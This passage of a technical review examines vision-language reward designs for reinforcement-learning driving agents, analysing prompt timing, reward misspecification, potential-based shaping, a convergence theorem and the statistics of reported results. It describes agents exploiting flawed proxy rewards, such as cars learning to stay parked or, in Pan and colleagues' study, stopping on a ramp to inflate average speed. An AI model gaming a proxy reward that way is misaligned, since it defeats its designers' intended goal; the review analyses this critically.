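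Waiting for each new prompt therefore looks like a good option in training. Ten thousand generations take 8.3 hours. Even if running them in a background thread currently adds no time to training, waiting for every prompt would lengthen a run from 56 hours to about 64, and each new prompt would be ready for the frame that triggered it.

A deployed policy computes no reward, so it doesn't need the generator, CLIP, the novelty check, the prompt cache or the network that predicts the next image. Of the 9.06 milliseconds, only the 3.87 for choosing an action would remain. The timing also appears to leave out the conversion of camera and laser-scanner data into a bird's-eye view, which a real car would need. The figure of 25 steps per second therefore applies neither to the training run, which managed about five, nor to a car that has finished learning.

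If a language model helps choose the actions, old information affects how the car drives, whereas in DriveMind it affects only what the agent learns. In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026), a large model periodically updates a stored summary of the scene, and a small network uses it to compute a fresh command at every step. LMDrive instead runs its model on every second step and repeats the old command in between. Based on an experiment that slowed the small network to LMDrive's rate, the paper attributes a third fewer red-light violations and the near-elimination of route deviations and timeouts to the fresh commands.

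### Labelling stored transitions later

DriveVLM-RL can use a slow generator without giving a scene the wrong prompts because it stores the camera images with each transition and adds the reward later. Every ten control steps, a separate process takes a batch of these transitions, runs the detector on them, runs the generator on those where the gate is open, and fills in the rewards. Training starts only after enough transitions have rewards.

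The generator writes each prompt from the transition's own frames, however long ago the car was there. A delay of an hour changes when the agent learns from a transition but not the reward it receives. In DriveMind, the system computes the reward immediately with whatever prompts it has, so a delay can permanently store the wrong number. (In VLM-RL the prompts never change, so late scoring makes no difference to the score.)

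Qu and colleagues handle late answers similarly in Found-RL. Each request to their vision-language model includes the simulated environment's number and the time step. A server batches the requests, and a marker shows which steps have received an answer, so the learner uses the model's guidance only on those steps.

Late labelling still needs enough computing power. The generator handles about one request per second. If each request covers one transition and the gate opens for 46% of transitions, 100,000 transitions need about 13 hours of generator time. Huang and colleagues consider this rate sufficient to keep the backlog under control. They also say that the minimum number of labelled transitions limits how out of date the rewards can be, but that minimum only delays the start of training and doesn't limit how long later transitions wait. If the backlog grew too large, some transitions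 could leave the replay buffer before they had a reward.

### Rewards the agent cannot predict

DriveMind's policy takes as input the bird's-eye view, the car's speed, steering angle and rate of turn, and ten points along the route. Wasif and colleagues mention saving the prompts for "policy conditioning", but they don't list them among the policy's inputs. The same action in response to the same view of a van can therefore receive different rewards, depending on which scene last triggered the prompt generator.

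Nothing in the critic's input distinguishes these cases, so even with more training it learns something close to their average. If half of the visits to the van receive the correct score of −0.025 and the other half receive +0.02, the average is −0.0025, and the penalty almost disappears.

DriveVLM-RL has a milder form of this problem. Its generator receives several camera frames, but its policy receives only one bird's-eye view. A walking pedestrian and one standing at the same spot can look identical to the policy but lead to different prompts. This also weakens the paper's convergence argument, in which the reward depends only on the current observation. The problem is milder because the missing information is about the road, so giving the policy several frames could supply it, whereas no number of frames would reliably reveal which of DriveMind's prompts is in use.

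With experience replay, the critic can learn from the same wrong reward many times, and DriveMind's stored transitions don't include the prompts. According to its implementation notes, the agent updates once per step, using 64 transitions drawn from a buffer of 50,000. An average transition is therefore used in about 64 updates before it leaves the buffer. (With the larger batch and buffer in the main text, the figure is 256.) If a late prompt gives 15 transitions the wrong reward, the critic learns from those rewards roughly a thousand times in total, at 64 updates each.

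Rewards from old prompts can still be valid. If the system scored a pedestrian crossing with prompts about that crossing, the reward remains reasonable after the car has moved on and the prompts have changed. Rewards are harmful when their prompts never suited the scene being scored.

### Storing, recomputing or showing the prompt

The simplest improvement is to store the prompt pair's ID number with each transition. At one trigger per 100 steps, a full replay buffer covers only about 500 or 1,000 pairs, so this takes almost no memory. The agent would learn as before, but the designer could find rewards that came from unsuitable prompts, and a program could correct those rewards.

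Correcting them also requires the image embedding. At two bytes per number, an embedding takes about 4 kilobytes, or 200 megabytes for 50,000 transitions. CLIP is frozen, so the embeddings never go out of date. When a pair of prompts arrives 15 steps late, the program can rescore those 15 transitions with 30 cosine similarities, plus the small term for the predicted next image. This would give DriveMind the main benefit of DriveVLM-RL's late labelling with very little extra memory and computation.

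Each transition needs prompts that suit its own scene, so rescoring the whole buffer with the newest prompts would be a mistake. Every stored crossing and junction would then be scored on its resemblance to, say, a blocked lane. If the generator has improved, it could rewrite the prompts for all 1,000 triggering scenes, provided the system has kept their images. At 2,975 milliseconds each, that would take about 50 minutes, so it might be worth doing a few times in a run but not after every update. The critic would also need time to adjust to the new rewards.

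Another option is to give the policy the prompts, for instance by adding their embeddings to its input. The critic would need them too, for both the current and the next observation. The agent could then learn that the same view has different values under different prompts. But this doesn't correct a wrong reward, and only makes it predictable. If the prompts describe pedestrians when a van is ahead, the agent can learn that the van brings no penalty whenever those prompts are in use.

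The policy would also need prompts after training, so the three-second generator would have to run in the car, and a late or hallucinated prompt could directly affect the driving. Giving the prompts only to the critic avoids this, because a deployed car doesn't use the critic. The critic's estimates should become more accurate, but without seeing the prompt, the policy would still have to drive the same way whichever prompt was in use.

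## How a misspecified prompt changes what the agent optimises

A prompt can reward the wrong driving even when it arrives on time. It is misspecified if one policy earns a higher return from the language score than another policy that the designer thinks drives better.

The definition compares policies because an agent collects reward over a whole drive, so a prompt can rank individual scenes correctly and still favour bad driving. Suppose a clear street scores 0.13 and a busy junction 0.05, which is the right order if the score measures safety. With a discount factor of 0.99, a car that waits on the clear street forever gets a total discounted reward of 13. A car that reaches the junction after 10 steps, takes 50 steps to cross it and continues on a clear street gets about 10. Waiting therefore gets the higher reward, even though the designer wants the car to cross.

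Almost every prompt ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. These errors matter only among policies that training can find, and most among those with the highest language return, because training moves towards them.

A prompt can fail because it omits something the designer wants. For example, a parked car satisfies "no collisions occur". The scorer can also misinterpret the words a prompt does include, as CLIP may do with the "no" in this example. Finally, the system can apply a prompt to the wrong situation, as when DriveMind scores a blocked lane with prompts about a pedestrian.

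A designer can tell these causes apart by considering how a careful person would score every frame by the plain meaning of the prompt. If the person's scores would also favour the parked car, a better scorer won't help, and the designer has to add the missing requirement. If the person's scores would favour good driving but CLIP's don't, the designer has to change the wording or the scorer. If the person's scores would go wrong only after the scene has changed, the system needs to replace its prompts sooner. The causes can also combine. The prompt "A car is driving safely" requires driving, but a still image can't show whether the car is moving.

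### Agents that barely move

The clearest evidence from driving concerns omitted requirements. Wasif and colleagues compared DriveMind with several methods that score scenes against language but have no vehicle-state terms. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Agent | Average speed (km/h) | Distance per episode (m) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-SR | 0.53 | 48 | 0% |
| RoboCLIP | 0.44 | 146 | 0% |
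| VLM-RM | 0.20 | 36 | 0% |
| LORD | 0.17 | 45 | 0% |
| LORD with a speed reward | 18.9 | 1,783 | 67% |

The two LORD agents are the most informative because both avoid the same collision sentence. Adding a reward for speed took the agent from a crawl to 18.9 km/h, so the missing requirement was movement. The addition didn't tell the agent when to slow down, however, and its average collision speed of 2.8 km/h was the highest of the 15 methods in the comparison. (Several of the baseline results match those published with VLM-RL in 2024, so this is probably not an independent replication.)

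The four slow agents were not completely stationary. A car moving at just under 1 km/h would cover only 25 metres before the 90-second rule ended its episode. All four agents averaged more than that, so at least some of the cars must have sometimes moved faster. Dividing distance by speed gives a rough episode length of 5 to 20 minutes.

It is unclear whether the agents learned to restart the 90-second clock or drifted forward without learning to do so. If the simulator's steps were short, they had little incentive to learn this. With steps of 0.05 seconds, the rule takes effect 1,800 steps after the car stops. At a discount factor of 0.99, a 100-point penalty that far ahead counts as about a millionth of a point.

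Adding a second prompt doesn't supply the missing goal. When Wasif and colleagues removed DriveMind's vehicle-state terms, the agent still had present and ideal prompts written for its surroundings, but it averaged 0.58 km/h, with 2% route completion and a success rate of zero. A stationary car can do well on both the language score and the small term for the predicted next image.

The formula still included a task reward, which the DriveMind paper describes only as something the environment provides, such as a reward for progress along the route. A substantial progress reward would have given the agent a reason to drive, so the result suggests that this term was small, absent or unrelated to progress. Anyone trying to reproduce DriveMind would need to know which.

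A similar experiment with DriveVLM-RL had a very different result. Huang and colleagues removed the vehicle-state terms and kept only the combined language score. The resulting agent averaged 14.0 km/h and succeeded on 40% of the routes, compared with 14.5 km/h and 57% for the full system. They nonetheless describe it as nearly stationary, a failure they call "defensive stagnation".

It is not obvious how a language score could train a car to follow a route, so this result needs an explanation. The agent's figures are very close to those of VLM-RL, which averaged 14.4 km/h and also succeeded on 40% of the routes in the same tests. VLM-RL's reward includes the vehicle-state terms, so the reduced version may have kept more of that reward than its description implies. This is a guess, and the figures come from a single training run. If the description is accurate, a language score alone can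 sometimes train an agent to drive, and DriveMind's result is less general than it looks.

### Why LORD was fast in training and slow in testing

In the DriveVLM-RL experiments, LORD failed in a different way. During training it averaged 15.8 km/h but covered only 111 metres per episode, which takes about 25 seconds at that speed. In testing it averaged 0.36 km/h and covered 4 metres.

Huang and colleagues say that the agent learned to avoid collisions by suppressing movement. This explanation fits the test results but not the training speed of 15.8 km/h. Only 6% of training episodes involved a collision, and 25 seconds is too short to trigger the rule against standing still, so the episodes most likely ended because the car left its lane. LORD has no reward for staying near the centre, although the agent loses its future reward when it leaves the lane.

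The averages may also combine very different runs. The standard deviation of the distance across three runs was 130 metres, larger than the average. Two runs of 36 metres and one of 261 would give about the same average and standard deviation, so a 25-second episode may not have been typical.

The lack of a direct reward for driving explains LORD's test results better than the wording of its negative prompt. Huang and colleagues suggest that the prompt overfitted to the training environment, but the test routes were in the training town, and other agents also drove far more slowly in testing. RoboCLIP's speed fell from 11.1 km/h in training to 0.13 in testing, and VLM-RM's from 10.9 to 0.08. An agent trained only on a collision penalty, with no prompt, fell from 15.2 to 0.45. None of these agents was directly rewarded for driving.

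Randomness may explain the drop in speed. If the reward hardly depends on the action, soft actor-critic's entropy bonus encourages the agent to keep acting randomly during training. Tests often use the policy's average action rather than a random sample, and an average close to zero throttle would leave the car stationary. This could also explain why several different rewards produced the same pattern, but it is an inference from the figures.

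### When ending the episode pays

The level of the score matters as well as the ranking of scenes. If an agent receives the same reward c at every step for T steps, its return is

G = c × (1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

A constant reward of c per step gives a discounted return of 100c when γ = 0.99 and the episode never ends. If the reward is +0.13 per step, staying in the episode gives a return of 13, even if the car does nothing useful. At −0.10 per step, the return from staying is −10, so crashing immediately is better unless the crash penalty exceeds 10.

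The penalty also has to apply to every event that ends the episode. If crashing carries a penalty of 50 but drifting 3 metres off centre carries none, an agent with a negative reward has an incentive to drift. A smaller penalty is enough when the episode would soon end anyway. With 100 steps left, for example, the agent loses 6.3 by continuing, so any penalty above that is enough.

Two prompts can therefore rank all images identically and still lead an agent to learn opposite behaviour. Suppose the second prompt's scores are always 0.23 lower than the first's. If episodes never ended, this would subtract 23 from every policy's return and leave their ranking unchanged. Because episodes do end, a policy that finishes them early avoids part of this reduction. An average score of 0.13 under the first prompt becomes −0.10 under the second.

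DriveMind is exposed to this problem because it adds the language score to the reward. However, its average language score of 0.130 in Town 2 is reassuring, and Wasif and colleagues found negative scores in only 12% of frames. The vehicle-state product can also add as much as 1 to the reward at each step. The incentive to end an episode would be strongest early in training, when bad driving keeps that product near zero, and would exist only if the current prompts produced negative scores.

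Omitting the 1 from LORD's formula could explain the agent's short training episodes, but not why the same agent stood still in testing. Without the 1, the agent could have reduced its total penalty by driving out of its lane to end the episode early. The version of LORD in DriveMind's comparison also stayed in its episodes for many minutes, although the DriveMind appendix gives the formula without the 1. That behaviour fits the original formula better, unless a separate penalty discouraged the agent from ending episodes early.

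VLM-RL and DriveVLM-RL mostly avoid the sign problem. The product of their four factors is never negative, so their agents always have something to gain from continuing the episode.

In Huang and colleagues' experiment without collision penalties, hitting another vehicle still ended the episode. An agent earning 0.5 per step would lose up to 50 in future return by crashing, so avoiding vehicles doesn't show that the prompts alone taught it to be careful.

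Collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles didn't end the episode, and Huang and colleagues rightly treat these as the better test. At the end of training, at least one such collision occurred in 27% of episodes for DriveVLM-RL, 34% for VLM-RL and 33% for ChatScene-PPO, which has a hand-written reward for smooth driving. VLM-RL's prompts about cars therefore didn't visibly reduce these collisions compared with ChatScene-PPO, though the comparison is imperfect because the two methods also use different learning algorithms.

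### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

A designer can add a language score without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide learning. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to extra rewards that lack a particular form. In this form, the designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s. The extra reward for moving from s to the next state s′ is

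F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, almost everything cancels:

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

This requires the potential to be zero once an episode ends. The total then depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

Suppose the potential is the language score, which is 0.02 on a clear road and −0.02 when a pedestrian is ahead. The agent receives −0.0398 for entering the pedestrian scene, 0.0002 for each step it waits there, and 0.0398 for leaving for a clear road. It gains nothing overall by finding a high-scoring view and staying there forever. For example, if it moves from a scene with a potential of 0 to one with a potential of 0.13, it receives 0.1287 and then loses 0.0013 per step, for a discounted total of 0, whereas using the score itself as the reward would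 give it a total of 13.

A wrong prompt used as a shaping potential can slow learning, but it can't make bad driving optimal. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding potential-based rewards has the same effect on updates as using the potential to set the learner's initial estimates of future return. A wrong prompt then acts like a bad first guess, which experience can correct. With a large neural network and limited training, the agent may still not correct it before training ends.

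DriveMind's prompts change during training, so it would need a potential that changes too. Devlin and Kudenko extended the result to this case in 2012. At step t, the extra reward becomes

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

The terms still cancel as long as the system subtracts the same score for a scene that it added on arrival. Suppose the car reaches a blocked lane that scores 0.02 with the old prompts, and new prompts then lower the score to −0.025. If the system adds the old score but subtracts the new one, about 0.045 remains in the agent's return. The system can avoid this by storing the first score and using it both times.

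The cancellation that makes a wrong prompt harmless also prevents a good prompt from adding a missing goal. If the basic reward only penalises collisions, staying parked is optimal. A potential based on "the car is making progress along its route" might encourage the agent to explore, but it would not change that optimum. Shaping is therefore most useful when the rest of the reward already describes good driving. In VLM-RL and DriveVLM-RL, language is also meant to change which behaviour is optimal, for instance by making it better to drive past a pedestrian slowly than fast.

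The rewards in VLM-RL and DriveVLM-RL are not potential-based. The vision-language score sets a target speed, which is used in one factor of a product, so changing the prompt can change the speed that earns the most reward. Huang and colleagues call the product a "shaping reward", but the 1999 guarantee that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged doesn't apply to it.

DriveMind adds its score to the reward without subtracting the previous scene's score, so staying in a view that scores 0.13 earns 8 more in the long run than staying in one that scores 0.05. Its term for the predicted next image is closer to potential-based shaping, because it resembles the γΦ(s′) half of the formula. Subtracting the current image's match with the ideal prompt would supply the other half, though prediction errors would still keep the terms from cancelling exactly.

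The driving rewards may still teach the right policy. Ng and colleagues showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, adding a reward that is not potential-based may make a suboptimal policy look best. For a particular task, other changes to the reward may be harmless, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out which ones are. If the added reward is not potential-based, the designer has to check the resulting behaviour.

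### What Theorem 3 leaves out

Theorem 3 in the DriveVLM-RL paper is no substitute for that check, because it guarantees improvement only on the system's own reward. In symbols,

J(πₖ₊₁) ≥ J(πₖ) − εₖ

Here πₖ is the policy after k rounds of training, J is its expected return and εₖ is an error. The reward used to calculate J is a measurable proxy for the good driving that Huang and colleagues want.

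The proof shows that the reward always lies between the collision penalty and 1, then applies a known result about soft actor-critic that requires a bounded reward and sufficiently flexible networks. The only fact it uses about the prompts is that a cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, which is true of any sentence.

The proof would still hold if the ideal and present prompts were swapped, but the system would then assign high target speeds to scenes that resemble crashes.

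A guarantee about driving would need a limit on how far the proxy differs from the intended return, J*. If the two differ by at most δ for every policy, then

J*(πₖ₊₁) ≥ J*(πₖ) − εₖ − 2δ

The limit δ can be large because small errors accumulate over many steps. If the reward is wrong by up to 0.05 per step, δ can reach 5 at a discount factor of 0.99, and a round of training that raises the proxy return could reduce the intended return by up to 10. Theorem 3 does not bound δ, and no general argument about soft actor-critic could, because δ depends on the prompts and the scorer.

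Huang and colleagues' guarantee doesn't establish convergence, even for the proxy. They say that the error diminishes during training, but part of it stays constant in their proof because of the limits of the critic's network. If that part were 0.1, the inequality would allow the return to fall by 10 over 100 rounds. Their J also omits the entropy bonus that soft actor-critic maximises, and a policy can gain entropy while losing return.

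### When a more capable agent does worse

Raising the proxy reward can lower the intended reward, even when the two usually rise together. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, before language-based rewards were common in driving research. They trained agents with nine flawed rewards in simulations of road traffic, COVID policy and blood-glucose control and in an Atari game, then measured how well the agents did on the intended rewards.

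In one traffic experiment, cars joined a highway from a ramp. The agent controlled the acceleration of some cars, and a model of human driving controlled the others. The intended reward favoured short commutes and gentle acceleration, but the proxy reward replaced commute time with average speed.

Maximising average speed can conflict with getting every driver home. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all ten might slow to 50 km/h, for an average of 50. If it stays on the ramp, the other nine can continue at 60, for an average of 54 across all ten. The proxy therefore scores the second outcome higher, although it leaves one driver stuck on the ramp.

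Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop their cars on the ramp, which raised the average speed but also the average commute time. The behaviour changed suddenly as network size increased, so it was hard to predict from the results of small networks.

Five of the nine flawed rewards led agents to do worse on the intended reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. The other four flawed rewards did not have this effect. In the Atari game, for instance, larger networks rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible also got higher game scores.

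Pan and colleagues also varied how precisely the traffic agent could control acceleration. With finer control, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the intended reward fell. A more capable agent can therefore do more harm without a noticeable change in the proxy reward.

The proxies and intended rewards were positively correlated in most cases, including some where the agents exploited the difference between them. Similarly, a designer might find that the language score agrees well with human ratings on ordinary drives, but that agreement may not hold for the unusual driving that the agent discovers during training.

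As a possible safeguard, Pan and colleagues compared each new policy's actions with those of a trusted one and used the difference to rank policies by how suspicious they looked. In the ramp experiment with the average-speed proxy, their best method ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 71% of the time. The other two methods did so 53% and 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

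In the later driving results, as in the ramp experiment, agents avoid trouble by keeping cars still. But standing still takes no skill, so even a weak agent can learn to do it. A stronger agent might find subtler ways to raise the language score, such as stopping where the view looks especially clear. The DriveMind and DriveVLM-RL comparisons can't show whether this happens as networks grow, because they use the same policy architecture for every reward.

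## What the driving experiments show

The driving experiments give fairly good evidence, with one important gap, that a language score makes an agent drive better than it would without one. The evidence that prompts generated for each scene work better than a fixed pair is weak, mainly because the comparisons change several other things at the same time.

### What a success rate measures

All three systems trained in CARLA's Town 2, and each success rate below is an average over three training runs with different random seeds.

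| | VLM-RL | DriveMind | DriveVLM-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 20 vehicles | 0, 20 or 40 vehicles | 20 vehicles, 20 pedestrians, 20 motorcycles, 20 bicycles |
| Test routes | 10 | Number not given | 10 |
| Success rate | 93% | 97% | 57% |
| Average speed in tests (km/h) | 19.3 | 19.4 | 14.5 |

The last column doesn't show that DriveVLM-RL is the worst driver, because VLM-RL succeeded on only 40% of routes when its developers reran it in the heavier traffic. VLM-RL's original tests had no pedestrians or cyclists, and Huang and colleagues say they did not yet consider traffic lights, so an agent could presumably run a red light and still succeed.

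VLM-RL's 93% success rate on the test routes also makes it sound safer than it is. At the end of training, 68% of episodes still included a collision. Both figures can be true because a training episode can last 3,000 metres, whereas the test routes are short. With no other traffic, VLM-RL completed every test route in Town 2, for a reported distance of 2,114 metres. The town has only about 1.4 kilometres of road, so this is almost certainly the total for all ten routes, or about 211 metres each.

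In training, VLM-RL's car covered an average of 1,780 metres per episode, which works out at one collision every 2.6 kilometres. At that rate, the car would have about 0.8 collisions over ten test routes. A 93% success rate means 0.7 failures over ten routes, so the two rates may reflect much the same driving, although the collision rate looks worse.

Another reason for caution is that Huang and colleagues tested the best saved version of each agent instead of the last one. If they chose that version by its results on the same ten routes, luck would have raised the scores. An agent that normally succeeds on 80% of routes has an 11% chance of finishing all ten, but a 90% chance of doing so at least once in 20 independent attempts. Successive versions of an agent are far from independent, so the real effect is smaller, and every method in the comparison had the same advantage. DriveMind's training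 included a check on fixed routes every 5,000 steps, or 200 in a full run, and Wasif and colleagues don't say which version produced the final results.

### VLM-RL against its rivals

Huang and colleagues report in their abstract that VLM-RL had a 10.5% lower collision rate and completed 104.6% more routes than the best earlier methods. Both figures come from training. The collision figure compares VLM-RL with Revolve, whose reward is program code written by a language model. The route figure compares it with LORD-Speed, which adds a speed reward to LORD's collision sentence.

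The standard error of a difference gives a rough idea of how much of a gap chance could produce. For two methods with n training runs each and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, it is

SE = √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n)

Researchers often want a gap of at least two standard errors before they take it seriously, and the threshold should be higher with only three runs per method.

VLM-RL completed an average of 4.4 routes per episode (standard deviation 0.25), compared with 2.15 (standard deviation 0.82) for LORD-Speed. This gap is 4.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that VLM-RL collides less often than Revolve is weak. VLM-RL collided in 68% of episodes and Revolve in 76%, but Revolve's results varied so much between runs that the gap is only half a standard error.

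That comparison is also unfair to VLM-RL, because a car that drives further has more chances to crash. Revolve's car averaged 671 metres per episode, so dividing its collision rate by its distance gives 1.13 collisions per kilometre. The same calculation gives 0.38 for VLM-RL, so the paper's own table supports a stronger headline claim than the one it made.

In the tests, Revolve's three agents succeeded on an average of 83% of routes, with a standard deviation of 24 points. Since no agent can exceed 100%, these figures mean that two agents succeeded on all or nearly all routes and the third on about half, so Revolve's weakness here was inconsistency between runs. VLM-RL's ten-point lead is about 0.7 standard errors, so the tests in Town 2 don't establish that language scores beat rewards written as code.

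The results from other towns support VLM-RL more strongly. Huang and colleagues tested the agents trained in Town 2 there without further training. Besides Revolve, the table includes ChatScene-SAC, which learned from a hand-written reward for smooth and safe driving. Each cell shows the success rate followed by the collision speed in km/h.

| Town | ChatScene-SAC | Revolve | VLM-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
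| 1 | 67%, 4.50 | 72%, 4.27 | 100%, 0.03 |
| 2 (training) | 73%, 1.18 | 83%, 1.53 | 93%, 0.02 |
| 3 | 77%, 1.60 | 53%, 5.22 | 87%, 1.14 |
| 4 | 70%, 6.85 | 40%, 10.0 | 70%, 2.15 |
| 5 | 73%, 2.14 | 53%, 5.35 | 87%, 0.46 |

VLM-RL's perfect score in Town 1 is a strong result, though thinner traffic may have helped. Town 1 has about twice as much road as Town 2, so the same 20 vehicles would be about half as dense. The agent also drove at 22.9 km/h there, close to the 23.8 km/h it reached in Town 2 with no traffic. But the routes in Town 1 were about 2.7 times as long, and both competing methods did slightly worse there than in the training town.

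The Town 4 results are less favourable to VLM-RL. It only equalled ChatScene-SAC, and its standard deviation was 28 points, so at least one of its three agents must have done badly. Revolve did much worse outside the training town, which is perhaps the best evidence in the paper that a language score can have an advantage over program code. However, the paper tested only one published Revolve reward, and another might have generalized better.

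All three agents have an average collision speed of 0.0 in an empty town, where no collisions occurred, so the researchers seem to count a route without a collision as zero. If so, the figure depends on both how often a car crashes and how fast it is moving when it does, and VLM-RL's 0.02 km/h in Town 2 mostly reflects how rarely it collides.

VLM-RL also worked with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that, unlike soft actor-critic, doesn't reuse old driving experience. With PPO, VLM-RL completed about 2.5 routes per training episode, well below the 4.4 it completed with soft actor-critic. But the other PPO agents completed fewer than one, which suggests that the reward doesn't depend on one algorithm.

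### Removing the language score

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of language, because VLM-RL's reward differs from the others in many other ways, such as multiplying its factors together. No run in the paper removes only the language score. The closest experiments remove one of the two prompts. The full system beat the version with only the ideal prompt by 4.9 standard errors and the version with only the present prompt by 2.8, so using both prompts clearly helped.

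Even that result depends on score limits that the paper doesn't report for the single-prompt versions. VLM-RL converts scores between −0.03 and 0 into target speeds. With only an ideal prompt, the score is half the match with that prompt, which would normally be well above 0 and set the target to the maximum in every scene. With only a present prompt, the score is minus half the match, which would be well below −0.03 and set the target to zero, yet that agent drove at 19.2 km/h. Huang and colleagues must have changed the limits for at least one version, and a poor choice of limits could account for some of the lost performance.

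DriveMind has the more direct experiment. Wasif and colleagues removed the difference between the ideal and present matches from the reward and trained three new agents. The success rate fell from 97% (standard deviation 6 points) to 67% (13 points):

(0.97 − 0.67) / √(0.06²/3 + 0.13²/3) = 0.30 / 0.083 ≈ 3.6

If the results follow a bell curve, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 3.6 standard errors about 4% of the time with so few runs, which is more often than in a large experiment. The other measures also worsened without the language score. Average speed fell from 19.4 to 17.6 km/h, and collision speed rose from 0.01 to 1.66 km/h. DriveMind then drove much like ChatScene-SAC, which uses a hand-written reward.

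This is good evidence that the extra term helped, but it doesn't show whether the words did. DriveMind's language score averages +0.130 per step in Town 2, and the agent stops earning it when the episode ends, so removing the score also removes a reason to avoid crashing. Wasif and colleagues didn't train an agent with a constant 0.130 in place of the language score, which would have shown how much of the 30 points comes from that incentive alone.

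The experiment could also understate the value of language because DriveMind's foresight term, which compares the predicted next image with the ideal prompt, stayed in the reward. Its weight is only 0.05, so the effect is probably small.

VLM-RL's results at different traffic densities suggest that the content of the prompts matters. The table gives average speed in km/h, then success rate.

| Other vehicles | ChatScene-SAC | Revolve | VLM-RL |
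|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0, 100% | 18.6, 100% | 23.8, 100% |
| 20 | 17.7, 73% | 18.4, 83% | 19.3, 93% |
| 40 | 17.3, 77% | 18.3, 73% | 16.1, 80% |

VLM-RL drove nearly a third slower in the densest traffic than in the empty town, while the other methods hardly slowed. The language score in its reward ties the target speed to the scene, so one would expect this slowdown if the score worked. Huang and colleagues call the behaviour intelligent and risk-aware. A simpler explanation is that any busy street lowers the score because the current prompt mentions two cars. A car that avoids crashing also spends longer stuck in queues, which would lower its average speed too.

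In the densest traffic, VLM-RL's cautious driving led to few extra successes. Its success rate was three points higher than ChatScene-SAC's, a difference of about 0.4 standard errors. Its collision speed was much lower, however, at 0.11 km/h compared with 2.71 km/h.

### Generated prompts against fixed ones

DriveMind succeeded on 97% of its routes and VLM-RL on 93%. The same calculation gives a gap of about one standard error:

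(0.97 − 0.93) / √(0.06²/3 + 0.04²/3) = 0.04 / 0.042 ≈ 1.0

If the two systems were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 40% of the time. If both groups ran three agents once on ten routes, the difference is one success, 29 out of 30 instead of 28.

VLM-RL's score of 93% left DriveMind almost no room for improvement, and this test is too small to detect a real four-point gain. For a gain that size to reach two standard errors, each method would need about 13 training runs, assuming the same spread between runs. At 56 hours each, DriveMind's runs alone would occupy its server for a month. A harder test, with more traffic or longer routes, would take less computing time to show whether DriveMind is better.

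But a larger gap wouldn't show that the generated prompts caused it. DriveMind also differs from VLM-RL in adding the language score outside the product, rewarding predicted future images and giving the policy different inputs. Running DriveMind with a fixed pair of prompts and everything else unchanged would isolate the effect of generating them. Wasif and colleagues removed three parts of the system one at a time, but did not run this test.

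One of DriveMind's three experiments makes it hard to credit the generated prompts for its four-point lead over VLM-RL. When the foresight term was removed and the prompts were kept, the success rate fell ten points to 87%, below VLM-RL's 93%. The paper concludes that foresight refines the driving and isn't critical, but the drop is more than twice DriveMind's lead. Neither result is firm, since the ten-point drop is about two standard errors and the six-point deficit against VLM-RL is about 1.4.

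Small differences in the set-up can change the success rate by more than four points. When Huang and colleagues replaced VLM-RL's own bird's-eye view with the one built into CARLA, keeping the same prompts and reward formula, success fell from 93% to 78%. DriveMind uses a third bird's-eye view, made from camera and laser-scanner data, which may make the road easier or harder for its policy to interpret, regardless of the language prompts.

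Traffic density is another possible cause. DriveMind doesn't specify whether the tests in its main results table used 0, 20 or 40 other vehicles, or a mixture. VLM-RL's success rate ranges from 100% to 80% across those settings.

DriveVLM-RL's comparison with VLM-RL is fairer in one respect, because the same group ran both systems in the same traffic. DriveVLM-RL succeeded on 57% of the test routes and VLM-RL on 40%. DriveVLM-RL's three runs had a standard deviation of 15 points, which gives its average a standard error of 8.7 points. Even if VLM-RL's result had no error, the 17-point gap would be only about two standard errors. If VLM-RL's runs varied as much as DriveVLM-RL's, the gap would be 1.4 standard errors.

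VLM-RL is close to DriveVLM-RL without the generated prompts, since the two systems share the same fixed sentences and the same kinds of vehicle-state terms. However, the limits for the language score are ten times as far apart in DriveVLM-RL, and it applies the fixed prompts to a bird's-eye view, whereas VLM-RL applied them to camera images. Running DriveVLM-RL with its gate permanently closed would therefore be a cleaner baseline than VLM-RL.

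The experiments that altered DriveVLM-RL's parts provide little conclusive evidence, because each altered version was trained only once. If single runs have a standard deviation of 15 points, as the full system's runs did, the difference between one altered run and the full system's average has a standard error of 17 points. Calling the generator on every frame lowered the success rate by 27 points, or 1.6 standard errors. Switching the generated prompts to the bird's-eye view lowered it by 14 points, or 0.8 standard errors.

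The case for DriveVLM-RL rests more on the agreement between several results than on any single one. Huang and colleagues report that it had the highest success rate and a collision speed of 1.75 km/h, compared with 10.09 km/h for the best competing method that uses a vision-language model. Because energy rises with the square of speed, an impact at 10.09 km/h has about 33 times the energy of one at 1.75 km/h. In the runs without a collision penalty, DriveVLM-RL also hit pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles least often. These measures aren't independent, but Huang and colleagues' claim that generated prompts help with such road users is plausible, because the fixed prompts never mention them.

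Huang and colleagues make a narrower claim about unseen towns. They say that the safety advantage persists "most clearly" and cite the lowest collision speed in every such town. In their summary, they make no similar claim about the success rate, and a car that collides at low speed may still fail to reach its destination.

### Fewer collisions per episode, but not per kilometre

During training, DriveVLM-RL collided in 19.0% of episodes and VLM-RL in 40.7%. Yet DriveVLM-RL had slightly more collisions per kilometre, 1.61 compared with 1.50. Both can be true because the first measure divides by the number of episodes and the second by the distance driven.

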